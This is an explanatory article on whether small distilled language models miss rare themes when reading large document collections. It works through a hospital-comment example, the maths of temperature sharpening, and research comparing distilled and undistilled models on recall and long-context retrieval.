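# Do small distilled models lose rare content when reading long document collections?

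## What small distilled models are, and where rare content can be lost

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This ability also lets it answer questions about documents, classify them and summarise them. Companies, public bodies and researchers now use these models to read material in bulk, such as survey answers, complaints, reports, chat logs and transcripts of other AI systems' work. Makers usually sell models at several prices, and bulk reading tends to go to the cheaper ones. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5*, for example, recommends the company's cheapest current model for high-volume work such as classification and extraction. Many cheap models learned partly by imitating larger ones, a method known as distillation. For people who read only the summaries, it matters whether these models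 miss content found in only a few documents or report content found in none.

Suppose a hospital group collects 10,000 comments from patients, and a model writes a two-page report on them for a manager. Only 20 of the comments (0.2%) complain that test results went to an old address, but they point to a breach of privacy and may be the most urgent in the collection.

### The basic terms

Models read text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A 60-word comment is about 80 tokens, and the hospital's 10,000 comments are about 800,000. The count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic says the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, which would raise the hospital's total from 800,000 to just over a million.

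That difference can matter because every model has a context window, the most text it can take in at one time. Haiku 5.5 has a window of one million tokens, so the collection would fit by the older count but not by the newer one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth of context windows from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to one million and in one case ten million. The size of a window limits how much text a model can accept, but it indicates little about how well the model reads that text.

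A small model has few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the open OLMo-2 family, for example, the model with one billion parameters is small compared with the one with 13 billion. When a developer doesn't disclose its models' sizes, its cheapest tier has to stand in for "small", but price is a weaker measure because it also depends on hardware and business strategy.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on information from another model, the teacher. The student is typically smaller, according to the definition in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026). *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on building a specialised statistics model, explains the difference between the two common forms of distillation.

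In word-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. After "the nurse was very", a teacher might give "kind" 60%, "helpful" 25% and "rude" 1%, and training pushes the student towards all of these probabilities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes the target as the teacher's relative preferences among all tokens, whereas ordinary training uses only the token that actually came next. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, training reduces the forward KL divergence, Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)), usually in a weighted mix with the ordinary training loss.

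In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as if they were reference answers written by a person. Training reduces −Σ log p(r), where r runs over the successive tokens of the teacher's answer. For example, a hospital could have a large model label 50,000 old comments and then train a small model on the labels. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes this form as widely adopted in practice. One reason, as *StatLLaMA* points out, is that companies that sell a closed model often withhold its probabilities, so outsiders have only its written output. The student is then trained only on what the teacher happened to write, and a large part of the case against distilled readers concerns whether this removes unusual content.

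Recall is the share of the real items that a model finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that are real. If 20 comments complain about old addresses, and a model flags 25 comments but only 15 of them correctly, its recall is 75% (15 of 20) and its precision is 60% (15 of 25). A model with low precision on themes reports themes that are not in the comments. For example, it might write a paragraph on lost blood samples when no patient mentioned any.

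Plain accuracy is nearly useless for measuring how well a model finds rare content. A model that flags nothing labels 9,980 of the 10,000 comments correctly, which gives it 99.8% accuracy but zero recall. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues more generally that a student can match its teacher's score on the main metric without keeping the abilities that metric hardly tests. This is a logical argument and does not establish how large the loss is in any given student.

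Recall is hard to measure outside an experiment because nobody knows the true number of rare items. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. For six companies, a human team and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 separately searched the same kinds of public document. The agent missed information that the people found on 4 to 16 indicators per company (eight on average), and the people missed information that the agent found on 8 to 17 (13 on average). Neither had full recall, and the researchers could tell only by pooling the findings. The people's errors were mostly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and telling the difference often took an expert. The agent did worst on training data and computing resources, where it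 added almost nothing to the human findings. The researchers guess that those answers required reading a few documents in depth. They did not compare large models with small ones, so the case illustrates both kinds of error but doesn't show whether model size affects them.

### Two ways to read a collection

The simplest way to have a model report on 10,000 comments is to put them all in one prompt, with an instruction at the start or end. This works only if the collection fits in the model's context window. Every comment is then available at once, and the model could in principle connect the first complaint about an old address with the twentieth. But those 20 comments take up about 1,600 of 800,000 tokens, and their position may matter too, since models are often less accurate on material in the middle of a long input (the "lost in the middle" effect). *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (2025),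 which tests distilled models on long inputs, allows for this effect by moving the passage that holds the answer through ten evenly spaced positions and averaging the results.

In the alternative, chunked reading, a program splits the collection into short chunks, the model takes notes on each one separately, and the same model or another one merges the notes. Splitting 10,000 comments into 100 chunks of 100 shrinks each prompt to about 8,000 tokens, so the model reads each complaint alongside 99 other comments instead of 9,999.

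The drawback of splitting the comments into chunks is that the complaint no longer looks like a pattern. If the 20 comments are scattered at random, about 18 of the 100 chunks will contain one, and only one or two chunks will contain more than one. In nearly every chunk where it appears, the complaint therefore looks like a stray remark by a single patient. A model told to note "recurring issues" would discard it in almost every chunk, which is correct given the text it was shown. Only the merging step can show that the remarks from these 18 or so chunks are the same complaint.

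Liu and colleagues list other systems that compress the prompt, keep a running memory, search for relevant passages before reading, or hand the work to agents. Searching first suits someone who already knows what to look for, but the hospital manager does not.

### Four stages at which a rare item can disappear

Between the patient's comment and the manager's report, a rare item has to survive four steps.

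Rare content may be lost when the model reads the text. The model processes the comment, but the detail about the address doesn't affect its later output, perhaps because the comment is mainly about parking and mentions the test results in its last line.

A small distilled model may detect rare content but leave it out of its notes. For example, its notes on a chunk might omit a comment about results going to an old address, even though the model would correctly identify that comment if asked directly whether one exists. The notes would look the same if the model had failed to detect the comment, so only a direct question can distinguish the two failures.

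Rare content may disappear into a larger theme. Suppose the notes record 14 of the 20 privacy complaints, a recall of 70%, but the merging step then groups them under "communication problems" with 600 comments about unanswered telephones. The manager reads that about 6% of patients were unhappy with communication, which is true, but the report no longer mentions the privacy breach. Recall measured on documents can therefore differ greatly from recall measured on themes.

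Finally, a rare theme may be cut from the summary. For example, if the merged list has 60 themes sorted by number of mentions and the report has room for ten, a theme with 14 mentions that ranks below the top ten is cut, however carefully the model read. The pipeline's design causes this loss, so even the largest model would leave the theme out if instructed to list the ten most common themes.

Most of this is hard to see with a single prompt, because the steps run together inside one answer. Chunked reading produces notes, so a person who suspects a loss can search them for "address" and see how far the complaint got. Partial losses matter too, because if only one of the 20 complaints reaches the report, the manager will take it for an isolated mistake.

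### Three things that "losing the rare" can mean

Research on small and distilled models often says that they lose what is rare, and the phrase covers three different failures.

One way a model can lose rare content is through a gap in memory, where it cannot state an obscure fact from its own parameters without being given a document. Large models have these gaps too. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 791,060 little-known facts in Arabic and English, and each model did not know between 67% and 93% of them in each language. Larger models still tend to know more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed size of commercial models from the obscure facts they know, and cites earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

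The distillation method also affects what a model remembers. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), standard distillation late in training improved a student's reasoning but reduced its recall of facts, though a modified method eased the trade-off. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of this failure, in which the student sets out a chain of lookups in the correct form but gives 0135 where the memorised table has 8135.

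Missing a passage is different from forgetting a fact learned in training, because the passage is in the prompt. The best early evidence that shrinking a model affects these abilities differently comes from *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), which tested models shrunk by deleting parameters and smaller versions trained from the start. Cutting size by more than 30% significantly damaged recall of facts from training, but a cut of 60–70% largely preserved the ability to use information in the prompt, including retrieving answers from a long context. This is encouraging for using small models to read documents, but the paper tested models from 2023 and none were trained by a teacher model. Retrieving an answer is also easier than the hospital's task, since the model is told what to look for.

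The third failure is a dropped theme, where the model has read the passage and could quote it on request but still leaves it out of the report. Memory tests and search tests don't measure this failure of selection. Wang lists the loss of rare modes and minority classes among the problems a student model may have even when its average score holds up. However, the evidence for this comes largely from work on model-generated data, which is fairly different from a report on patients' comments.

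Losing rare content while reading a long collection means missing passages or dropping themes. Gaps in what a model remembers from training affect this indirectly at most, for instance if the model passes over a comment because it does not recognise the name of an uncommon drug. Good experiments check how much memory contributes to reading scores, as *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* does by also testing models without the documents.

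### What makers disclose about their cheap models

A buyer choosing between a maker's cheap model and its expensive one can usefully give both the same collection and compare their reports. This comparison cannot show what distillation does, because the two models differ in several ways at once and the maker usually doesn't disclose the most important differences.

Wan and colleagues graded 13 companies and found that six, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size. Seven of the 13 disclosed which other models theirs derived from, such as a teacher. Those grades cover flagship models in 2025, and the record for cheap models since then looks similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document, mentions the "smaller size" of the Luna model, but its section on training gives neither a parameter count nor a teacher. *GPT-5.6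 Lands in Limbo*, a news report on the launch, lists parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed for all three models in the family. Anthropic's published specifications for Haiku 5.5 give prices, limits and dates, but not its size or training method.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the smaller models in that series, "Flash size and below", use distillation. It also states that Google saves storage by keeping a sparse approximation of the teacher's probabilities, with k entries instead of the whole vocabulary.

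European law may eventually force makers to disclose more. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template counts data from distillation as synthetic data that they must declare, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. So far, this has produced little useful information. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research group's assessment of these summaries, gives the ones for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group could find no summary for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite or Haiku 4.5. The overall grades don't show whether a maker has named a teacher, and the section on synthetic data was one of the better parts of Luna's summary, scoring 93% for transparency in AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). The form has a field for the models on the market that generated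 the synthetic data, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the large model Claude Opus 5 lists only types of model there, such as "large language models", and no names.

Default settings also differ between models. Current models let users choose how much they reason before answering, and Anthropic sets this effort to medium by default for Haiku 5.5 and to high for the more expensive Sonnet 5.5. Comparing the two at their defaults therefore also compares different amounts of reasoning. Commercial models don't come in pairs trained with and without a teacher, so to isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher has to train the same student both ways, as *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* does for memory and reasoning.

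There are two main views on whether small distilled models lose rare content. The pessimistic view is that small size and distillation both favour common content, so such a model will lose the 20 patients' complaint more often than a large one would. The optimistic view is that reading a text takes far less capacity than remembering facts about the world, so a small distilled model will find the complaint well enough if people give it short pieces of text and clear instructions, and do some checking.

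## The case that distillation and small size cut off what is rare

The argument that small distilled models lose rare content rests on two claims. The first is that small models use their limited capacity for common patterns. The second is that distillation transfers a teacher model's likely outputs more faithfully than its unlikely ones.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys why models retain rare facts badly. In ordinary training, each passage shifts the parameters slightly, and the average shift a fact produces is proportional to its frequency. A fact that appears once in a million passages therefore gets a thousandth of the training signal of one that appears once in a thousand, and updates from more common material can overwrite it. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and theoretical work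 cited in the survey suggests that rare features suffer most from the interference. Larger models have more room. In one study the survey cites, limited capacity pushed models towards general rules and away from individual facts, while larger models stored the facts.

### How a sharpened teacher starves the tail

Distillation can reduce rare content a second time. At each position in a text, the teacher computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities: q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are the teacher's own. A lower temperature moves probability towards the tokens that already had most of it, and a higher temperature spreads it more evenly.

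In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) write the student's objective as T² · Σ q(i) · log(q(i) / p(i)), where p(i) is the student's probability at the same temperature. This is the KL divergence described earlier, multiplied by T² to keep training steps roughly the same size at any temperature. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the student matches all of the teacher's probabilities, including the smallest.

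Setting the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a teacher model, given a patient's comment, completes the sentence "The main complaint is about" with "parking" at probability 0.90, "waiting" at 0.08 and "privacy" at 0.02. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004. Dividing by their sum, 0.8168, gives about 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005, so the probability of "privacy" has fallen about fortyfold. If the developer instead keeps only the teacher's top two options, that probability falls to zero.

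| Option | Teacher (T = 1) | Sharpened (T = 0.5) | Top two only | Flattened (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.90 | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.691 |
| Waiting | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 0.206 |
| Privacy | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.103 |

The last column shows that distillation doesn't have to sharpen the teacher's distribution. Borkar and colleagues use a temperature of 2, which would raise "privacy" to about 10%. Sharpening happens mainly in sequence-level distillation, because developers commonly lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens to get cleaner text from the teacher. If the teacher in the example wrote 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, about 20 would say "privacy". At a temperature of 0.5, the expected number would be 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the student would never see the word as an answer. If the teacher always chose its most likely token, the student would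 never see it.

Developers can offset some of this by keeping real text in the training mix. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* combines the two objectives as (1 − α) · ordinary loss + α · KL divergence, and finds that a mixture generally works better than pure distillation (α = 1). The ordinary loss still rewards the student for predicting rare words that people actually wrote.

### A trade of recall for precision

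*Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) provides the best evidence that sharpening narrows a student. It defines precision as the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the student's output, and recall as the average log-probability that the student gives to samples from the true distribution. Both are negative, and closer to zero is better. High precision means the student produces plausible text, and high recall means it can produce most of the text that exists.

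Cha and Cho start with a simulation whose data are points on a plane, drawn from eight separate clusters. The teacher is a mixture of four Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions), each covering about two clusters, with weights of 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. The student is a single Gaussian. When they fitted it directly to the data, it ended up in the middle of the plane, where there were almost no points. Its precision was −20.26 and its recall was −2.64.

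They then sharpened the teacher by raising its weights to the power of 100, and trained a new student on the output. Precision improved to −0.70, but recall fell to −42.45, because the student now covered one region well and gave almost no probability to the rest. This sharpening is extreme. Even the component with a weight of 0.26, which is not rare, ends up with less than one ten-billionth of the weight of the largest component. The simulation shows how sharpening trades recall for precision, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much recall a real student would lose.

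Cha and Cho's language experiment uses milder settings. They treated SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the true distribution and generated ten million sequences from it. They trained a teacher with 360 million parameters on those sequences, generated ten million more from the teacher at each of four temperatures, and trained a student with 135 million parameters on each set. For comparison, they trained one student of the same size directly on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's text.

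| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at T = 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at T = 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at T = 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at T = 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| No teacher in between | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Recall falls steadily as the teacher becomes sharper, as the pessimistic view predicts. But compared with the student trained without a teacher, the student's recall was only 0.03 lower with the unsharpened teacher and 0.33 lower with the sharpest. Most of the loss therefore came from the temperature, which the developer chooses, rather than from learning through a teacher.

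The experiment is also limited as evidence about rare content because its recall is averaged over all text, so it doesn't show how much of the loss fell on unusual passages. The student models had completed only the first stage of training, and Cha and Cho leave open whether the same trade-off appears when developers distil a model to follow instructions. They think the trade-off is often desirable, since many users want a few good answers more than the full range of possible ones. But a manager who needs to hear about 20 complaints in 10,000 may prefer the full range.

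### Attempts to restore the tail

Developers may also discard a teacher's small probabilities to save storage. A vocabulary may contain 200,000 tokens, so they often save only the largest probabilities at each position, as Google does for its smaller Gemini 2.5 models. In pretraining runs with a teacher of three billion parameters and a student of 300 million, the student predicted text worse than one trained without a teacher when fewer than 25 probabilities were saved per position. It needed about 300 to come close to the result with the full set.

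The effect on the discarded tokens depends on the loss. If training sets their targets to zero, as in the "top two only" column above, the student learns to avoid them. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a different problem in a method where the student writes text and the teacher scores it. Rescaling the probabilities over the top k tokens raised the student's total probability for all other tokens, without guidance from the teacher. The proposed fix adds a single entry for the teacher's combined probability outside the top k, which restores the total but not how it is divided among individual tokens. The benefit of this fix shrinks as k grows.

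Even a full set of unsharpened probabilities gives unlikely tokens little influence on training. *Don't Ignore the Tail* (Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin, 2026) explains this by the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the student's score for a token, which is p(i) − q(i), the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives "privacy" a probability of 0.02 and the student gives it 0, the correction is 0.02. If the teacher gives "parking" 0.90 and the student gives it 0.50, the correction is 0.40, 20 times as large, so training fixes the common options first.

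Dasgupta and colleagues split the KL divergence into two parts, D = D₁ + a · D₂. D₁ compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the top K tokens, with all other tokens (the tail) combined into one entry. D₂ compares how the two models distribute probability within the tail, and a is the teacher's total probability for the tail. With K = 1 in the example, the tail has a probability of 0.10, of which "waiting" makes up 80% and "privacy" 20%. D₂ is therefore multiplied by only 0.10, or by 0.01 if the teacher gives "parking" a probability of 99%. Their method, Tail-Aware Distillation, divides a by its average over the sequence and multiplies the result by a constant, which worked best at about 2. This preserves the tail's influence even when the teacher is confident about most tokens.

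They tested this on five teacher-student pairs, with students of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks. With K = 10, the tail-aware students scored 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than ordinarily distilled students. For example, a student of Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 50.3% with tail-aware distillation and 49.1% with ordinary distillation. This supports the claim that ordinary distillation leaves useful information in the tail unused.

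The same results count against the stronger claim that distillation leaves a student worse off. The Phi-2 student scored only 45.3% when it trained on the same text without a teacher, and ordinary distillation beat training without a teacher in all five pairs. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that their loss and the ordinary one share the same end point, a student that matches the teacher on every token. Ordinary distillation therefore learns the tail slowly, but its objective doesn't prevent the student from learning it. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions about common sense and elementary science, so the gains don't show whether a tail-aware student would find more in a long document.

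### What students do not memorise

Borkar and colleagues measured how much memorised text fails to pass from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters, from the open Pythia family, on one million web passages, then distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion parameters using the same passages. As a baseline, they fine-tuned another model of the student's size without a teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens from it, could reproduce the next 50 exactly.

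The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student inherited 18, or 0.9%. The student memorised 706 passages in total. Both other models had also memorised 676 of them, and those 676 were unusually repetitive and predictable. The baseline memorised another 494 passages in all three training runs, while the student memorised them in none. In two other model families, the teacher also memorised the most and the student the least.

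A pessimist would see this as close to a direct demonstration that distillation passes on common content and drops rare content. Size alone can't explain the result, because the baseline model was the same size. Sharpening can't explain it either, because the temperature was 2, and higher temperatures reduced memorisation further. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to assign high probability to the exact words of a passage even when it can't predict them well, whereas a distilled student can keep a flatter distribution and so doesn't memorise the passage.

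In sequence-level distillation, a student trained on the teacher's written continuations memorised the same share of passages, 0.07%, but inherited 50 of the teacher's peculiar ones instead of 18. The teacher always wrote its most likely token, and for a memorised passage the most likely continuation is the passage itself, so the student trained on a full copy. The worked example would suggest instead that always writing the most likely token loses more.

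The 0.9% measures memorization, not the share of rare content that a student can find in a prompt. Failing to recite a web page is often a benefit, for privacy among other reasons, and the distilled student predicted new text slightly better than the baseline.

### Losses that researchers leave unreported

Ordinary evaluations might not reveal whether distillation removes rare content, since a student can lose abilities that its main score hardly tests. Wang proposes measuring the gap between teacher and student separately for each such ability, on inputs where that ability matters. For the hospital, those inputs would be comments containing a rare complaint, and the gap would be the difference in the number of complaints between the teacher's notes and the student's.

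Wang's paper includes a checklist of 50 distillation papers, chosen as representative examples rather than as a systematic sample. These papers usually judge success by the main score, often along with the model's size, speed or training cost. One of the exceptions, a test of distilled models for computer code, found differences in behaviour that accuracy scores had not shown, in up to 62% of cases. Wang wants researchers to publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" that names the intended use, the abilities the student must keep, the losses observed and the reasons for accepting them.

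Wang compares students with their teachers, which are usually larger, so any gap between them combines the effects of distillation and size. A model of the same size trained without a teacher might trail the larger model by as much or more.

### Rare in the collection, likely in the sentence

Most of this evidence concerns what a model generates or remembers. The inference from that to reading is weaker than it looks, because "rare" means something different in each case. In distillation, the tail consists of tokens that are unlikely given the text before them, whereas a complaint in the hospital's collection is rare because few patients make it. Given the comment "my test results went to my old address", a good teacher might assign "privacy" a probability of 0.95 as the subject of the complaint. Squaring and rescaling would raise that to about 0.997. Sharpening therefore helps the model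 identify this complaint, even though it appears in only 0.2% of the comments.

The pessimistic argument is stronger when a model has to choose what to mention. Suppose the last line of a long comment about parking mentions the old address, and the teacher would include the address in 30% of its notes on such a comment. If we treat the note as a single choice, sharpening the teacher by squaring and rescaling the probabilities cuts the 30% to about 16%, and always choosing the most likely note cuts it to zero. If all 20 complaints were of this kind, the teacher would record about six, a student of the sharpened teacher about three, and a student trained only on the most likely notes none. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests looking for damage from distillation in borderline choices about what to write down, more than in the recognition of plain statements.

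Gaps in a model's stored knowledge can also affect its reading when the text doesn't explain why a detail matters. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt. Diagnosing a disease requires already knowing about it, whereas understanding a complaint about an old address requires almost no special knowledge. Engineers' incident reports might fall in between.

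### Equal-sized models compared on reading

Some experiments compare distilled and undistilled models of equal size on reading tasks. Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Distilled Pretraining*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter teacher on one trillion tokens, then trained one-billion-parameter students on increasing amounts of the same data, with and without the teacher. At one trillion tokens the students had seen the same text as the teacher, so the distilled student no longer benefited indirectly from text that only the teacher had seen.

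With less training data, the distilled students were better at using information in the prompt, but this advantage shrank as the data grew. At one trillion tokens, the distilled student was still ahead on ordinary questions about a passage, but it had fallen behind at finding scattered facts in long texts (a "needle in a haystack" test) and at answering questions where the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Those questions test whether a model relies on the text in front of it.

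Goyal and colleagues attribute the losses to a problem with learning to copy. Models repeat material from a prompt partly through induction heads, circuits that locate an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. When the right next token is certain, real text shows only that token, while an imperfect teacher also assigns a little probability to wrong ones, which makes the training signal less clear. To test this, the researchers trained without the teacher's predictions on the 15% of tokens where the teacher was most certain. This recovered part of the loss on both of the weaker tasks without harming results on standard benchmarks.

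Distillation does harm reading here, but in almost the opposite way to what pessimists expect. The student did worse where only one answer was correct, because the teacher's probabilities were too spread out, but the teacher helped where several answers were possible. After "I work at", a training text shows only one continuation, perhaps "hospital", while the teacher also gives probability to "gym" and "café". In a simplified model where each token depends only on the one before it, Goyal and colleagues show that a student without a teacher needs about p/ε² times as many examples as a student with a perfect one. Here p is the number of possible next tokens and ε is the acceptable error, so the teacher's advantage grows with the number of alternatives.

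Goyal and colleagues' larger models showed the same pattern. On a set of school mathematics problems, a distilled and an undistilled student did about equally well with one attempt per problem. With 16 attempts, the distilled student solved 27% and the other 23%, because the distilled student's attempts were more varied. Cha and Cho found less variety after distillation, but they trained their students on text that a teacher had written at low temperatures. Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on the teacher's probabilities. A buyer who knows only that a cheap model is "distilled" can't tell which result applies.

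Other work finds that distillation improves retrieval from long texts. For *Short Data, Long Context* (2026), Huber, Chang and colleagues trained a student with 1.1 billion parameters in two stages, using Meta's Llama 4 Scout as the teacher. In the second stage they extended the student's context window from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000, but filled it with short documents, half of them under 500 words. A mask prevented the student from connecting one document with another, so the training data contained no long-range links. In all three position settings tested, the distilled student still did better on two sets of long-text retrieval tests than the same model trained on the same data without a teacher.

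Huber and colleagues attribute this to traces of position in the teacher's probabilities. Current models mark a token's position by rotating some of their internal numbers by an angle that depends on it. Huber and colleagues repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times, so that only the position changed, and looked at the teacher's output after each block. The ten most likely tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order shifted. A student that matches those small shifts can learn information about distant positions. Training only on the teacher's written answers would presumably pass on much less of this information.

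Huber and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously. They used one teacher and one student, their evidence for the mechanism is correlational, and both versions of the student trained with the longer window, which may account for part of the ability. An earlier report on the same approach, the *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), suggests how large the effect could be. A small model scored 99.78% on a needle-in-a-haystack test after this kind of distillation on short texts, and 80.22% after training on dedicated long texts. The two versions differed in their training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the teacher's contribution.

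Sequence-level distillation can also improve reading, at least when the teacher's text contains reasoning. *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* compares four open models with same-size versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a large model. Without documents, three of the four distilled versions answered fewer questions correctly than the originals, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 31%. Given 80 documents, one of which held the answer, all four distilled versions did better than the originals, and the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 48% to 61%. Their accuracy also depended less on the position of the right document.

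This gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that a student model that has lost facts must also read worse. It may come more from reasoning than from distillation itself, since the distilled versions worked through the documents one by one before answering. But just telling the original models to reason step by step didn't have the same effect, and with 80 documents it made three of the four worse.

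None of these experiments measures how many rare themes a model includes when it reports the themes in a collection, which is the hospital's task. Each gives the model a question that specifies what to find and scores whether the answer is right. A direct test would train the same student model with and without a teacher, plant a complaint in a known share of comments, such as 0.2%, and check for it in both the notes and the final report. Without such a test, the claim that distillation makes a model drop rare themes remains a plausible extrapolation from how student models write.

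## The case that cheap models read well enough

If the optimistic view is right and reading takes far less capacity than remembering, accuracy on documents in the prompt should rise with model size and then level off. After that, a larger model would add little, and the money would be better spent on shorter prompts, repeated readings and human checks.

*KV-LTM* (2026), a design for assistants that remember earlier conversations, hypothesizes that a model with fewer than 70 billion parameters can read stored conversations well enough, because it sees one session and one question at a time instead of the whole archive. The paper treats this as unproven and proposes a test comparing the small model with a larger one.

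### A plateau above the cheapest tier

*ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) provides the best evidence for levelling off. It contains 75,336 questions about invented conversations between office workers and an AI assistant. Each conversation has 80 to 120 messages, and the model may have to read 300 conversations before answering. Some questions need facts from as many as six messages. Others test "implicit connections". For example, a user mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks how to spend a relaxing weekend, and a good answer avoids activities that involve walking.

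Pakhomov and colleagues compared three price tiers of Google's Gemini 2.5. With 300 conversations in the prompt, the models answered these shares of questions correctly:

| Model | Implicit connections | Six facts to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 65.8% | 89.4% |
| Flash | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| Flash Lite | 39.8% | 52.2% |

Pro cost 6.84 cents per answer, 3.7 times as much as Flash at 1.85 cents, and scored 2.3 points higher on one task and 6 points higher on the other. On the second task, Flash gave a wrong answer 16.6% of the time and Pro 10.6%, so Flash made over 50% more errors.

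Flash Lite scored 24 points lower than Flash on implicit connections and 31 points lower on six facts. The plateau therefore didn't extend to the cheapest tier, which people tend to use for bulk reading. Distillation alone can't explain the drop, since Google uses it for both models. They may differ in size, other training and reasoning settings.

Flash Lite did much better with less to read at once. When it took notes on blocks of ten conversations and Flash answered from the notes, accuracy on implicit connections was 63.4%, almost the same as when Flash read everything. On a different set of questions, about users' preferences, accuracy was only 28.1% when Flash Lite took notes on all the conversations in a single pass, against 68.0% when Flash took the notes. This suggests that the length of the input hurt the small model more than the content did. But reading in blocks did worse when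 an answer depended on two pieces of evidence, scoring 57.7% against 65.5% for reading the whole history.

The choice of questions probably makes Gemini Flash look better than it is. Pakhomov and colleagues kept a question only if small models, including Flash, could answer it reliably when given just the relevant conversations. This isolates the effect of a long history, but it also excludes questions about any passage that only a larger model would understand.

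Cheap models have improved since these tests. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, and lists large-scale document analysis as a use. Luna's model page places it roughly where OpenAI's "nano" models used to be, at the bottom of the range. The 6% figure is OpenAI's own and covers general work, so it doesn't establish that the reading plateau now extends to the cheapest tier.

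### Looking up facts in long texts

Cheap models do best when asked for a specific fact. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals into the transcript of the television series *Friends*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 26 questions about them in a single prompt, with reasoning switched off. In one snippet, Joey signs up for banjo lessons, and Flash had to name the instrument. Flash answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven transcript lengths, and McKinnon found no tendency to miss facts in the middle of the text. The longest transcript was about 647,000 words, or 92% of Flash's context limit.

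The banjo snippet is 25 words long, about 0.004% of the longest transcript, so a passage can be far rarer than the hospital's 20 complaints and still be easy for a cheap model to find. But the test is small, and a model with a true accuracy of 89% would get 26 out of 26 about one time in 20. McKinnon also notes that the questions were not paraphrased or ambiguous and that the transcript contained no competing facts.

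Among open models, size can be a poor guide to how well a model retrieves a detail from a long input. *Accuracy Is Speed* (Yoshimura, van de Beek and Chiba, 2026), a paper on routing requests among models, tested five models on finding the value of one key in a long list of random keys and values. It used 50 queries at lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens in three languages. Phi3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was often the most accurate. It beat the larger Phi3-medium and, particularly at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, models with about eight billion parameters. IBM's two-billion-parameter Granite model did worse than the eight-billion version on short inputs but better at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. One of the eight-billion models was competitive up to 16,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond that. Matching a random key takes no understanding of the text, so the test measures how the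 models handle length more than how well they read.

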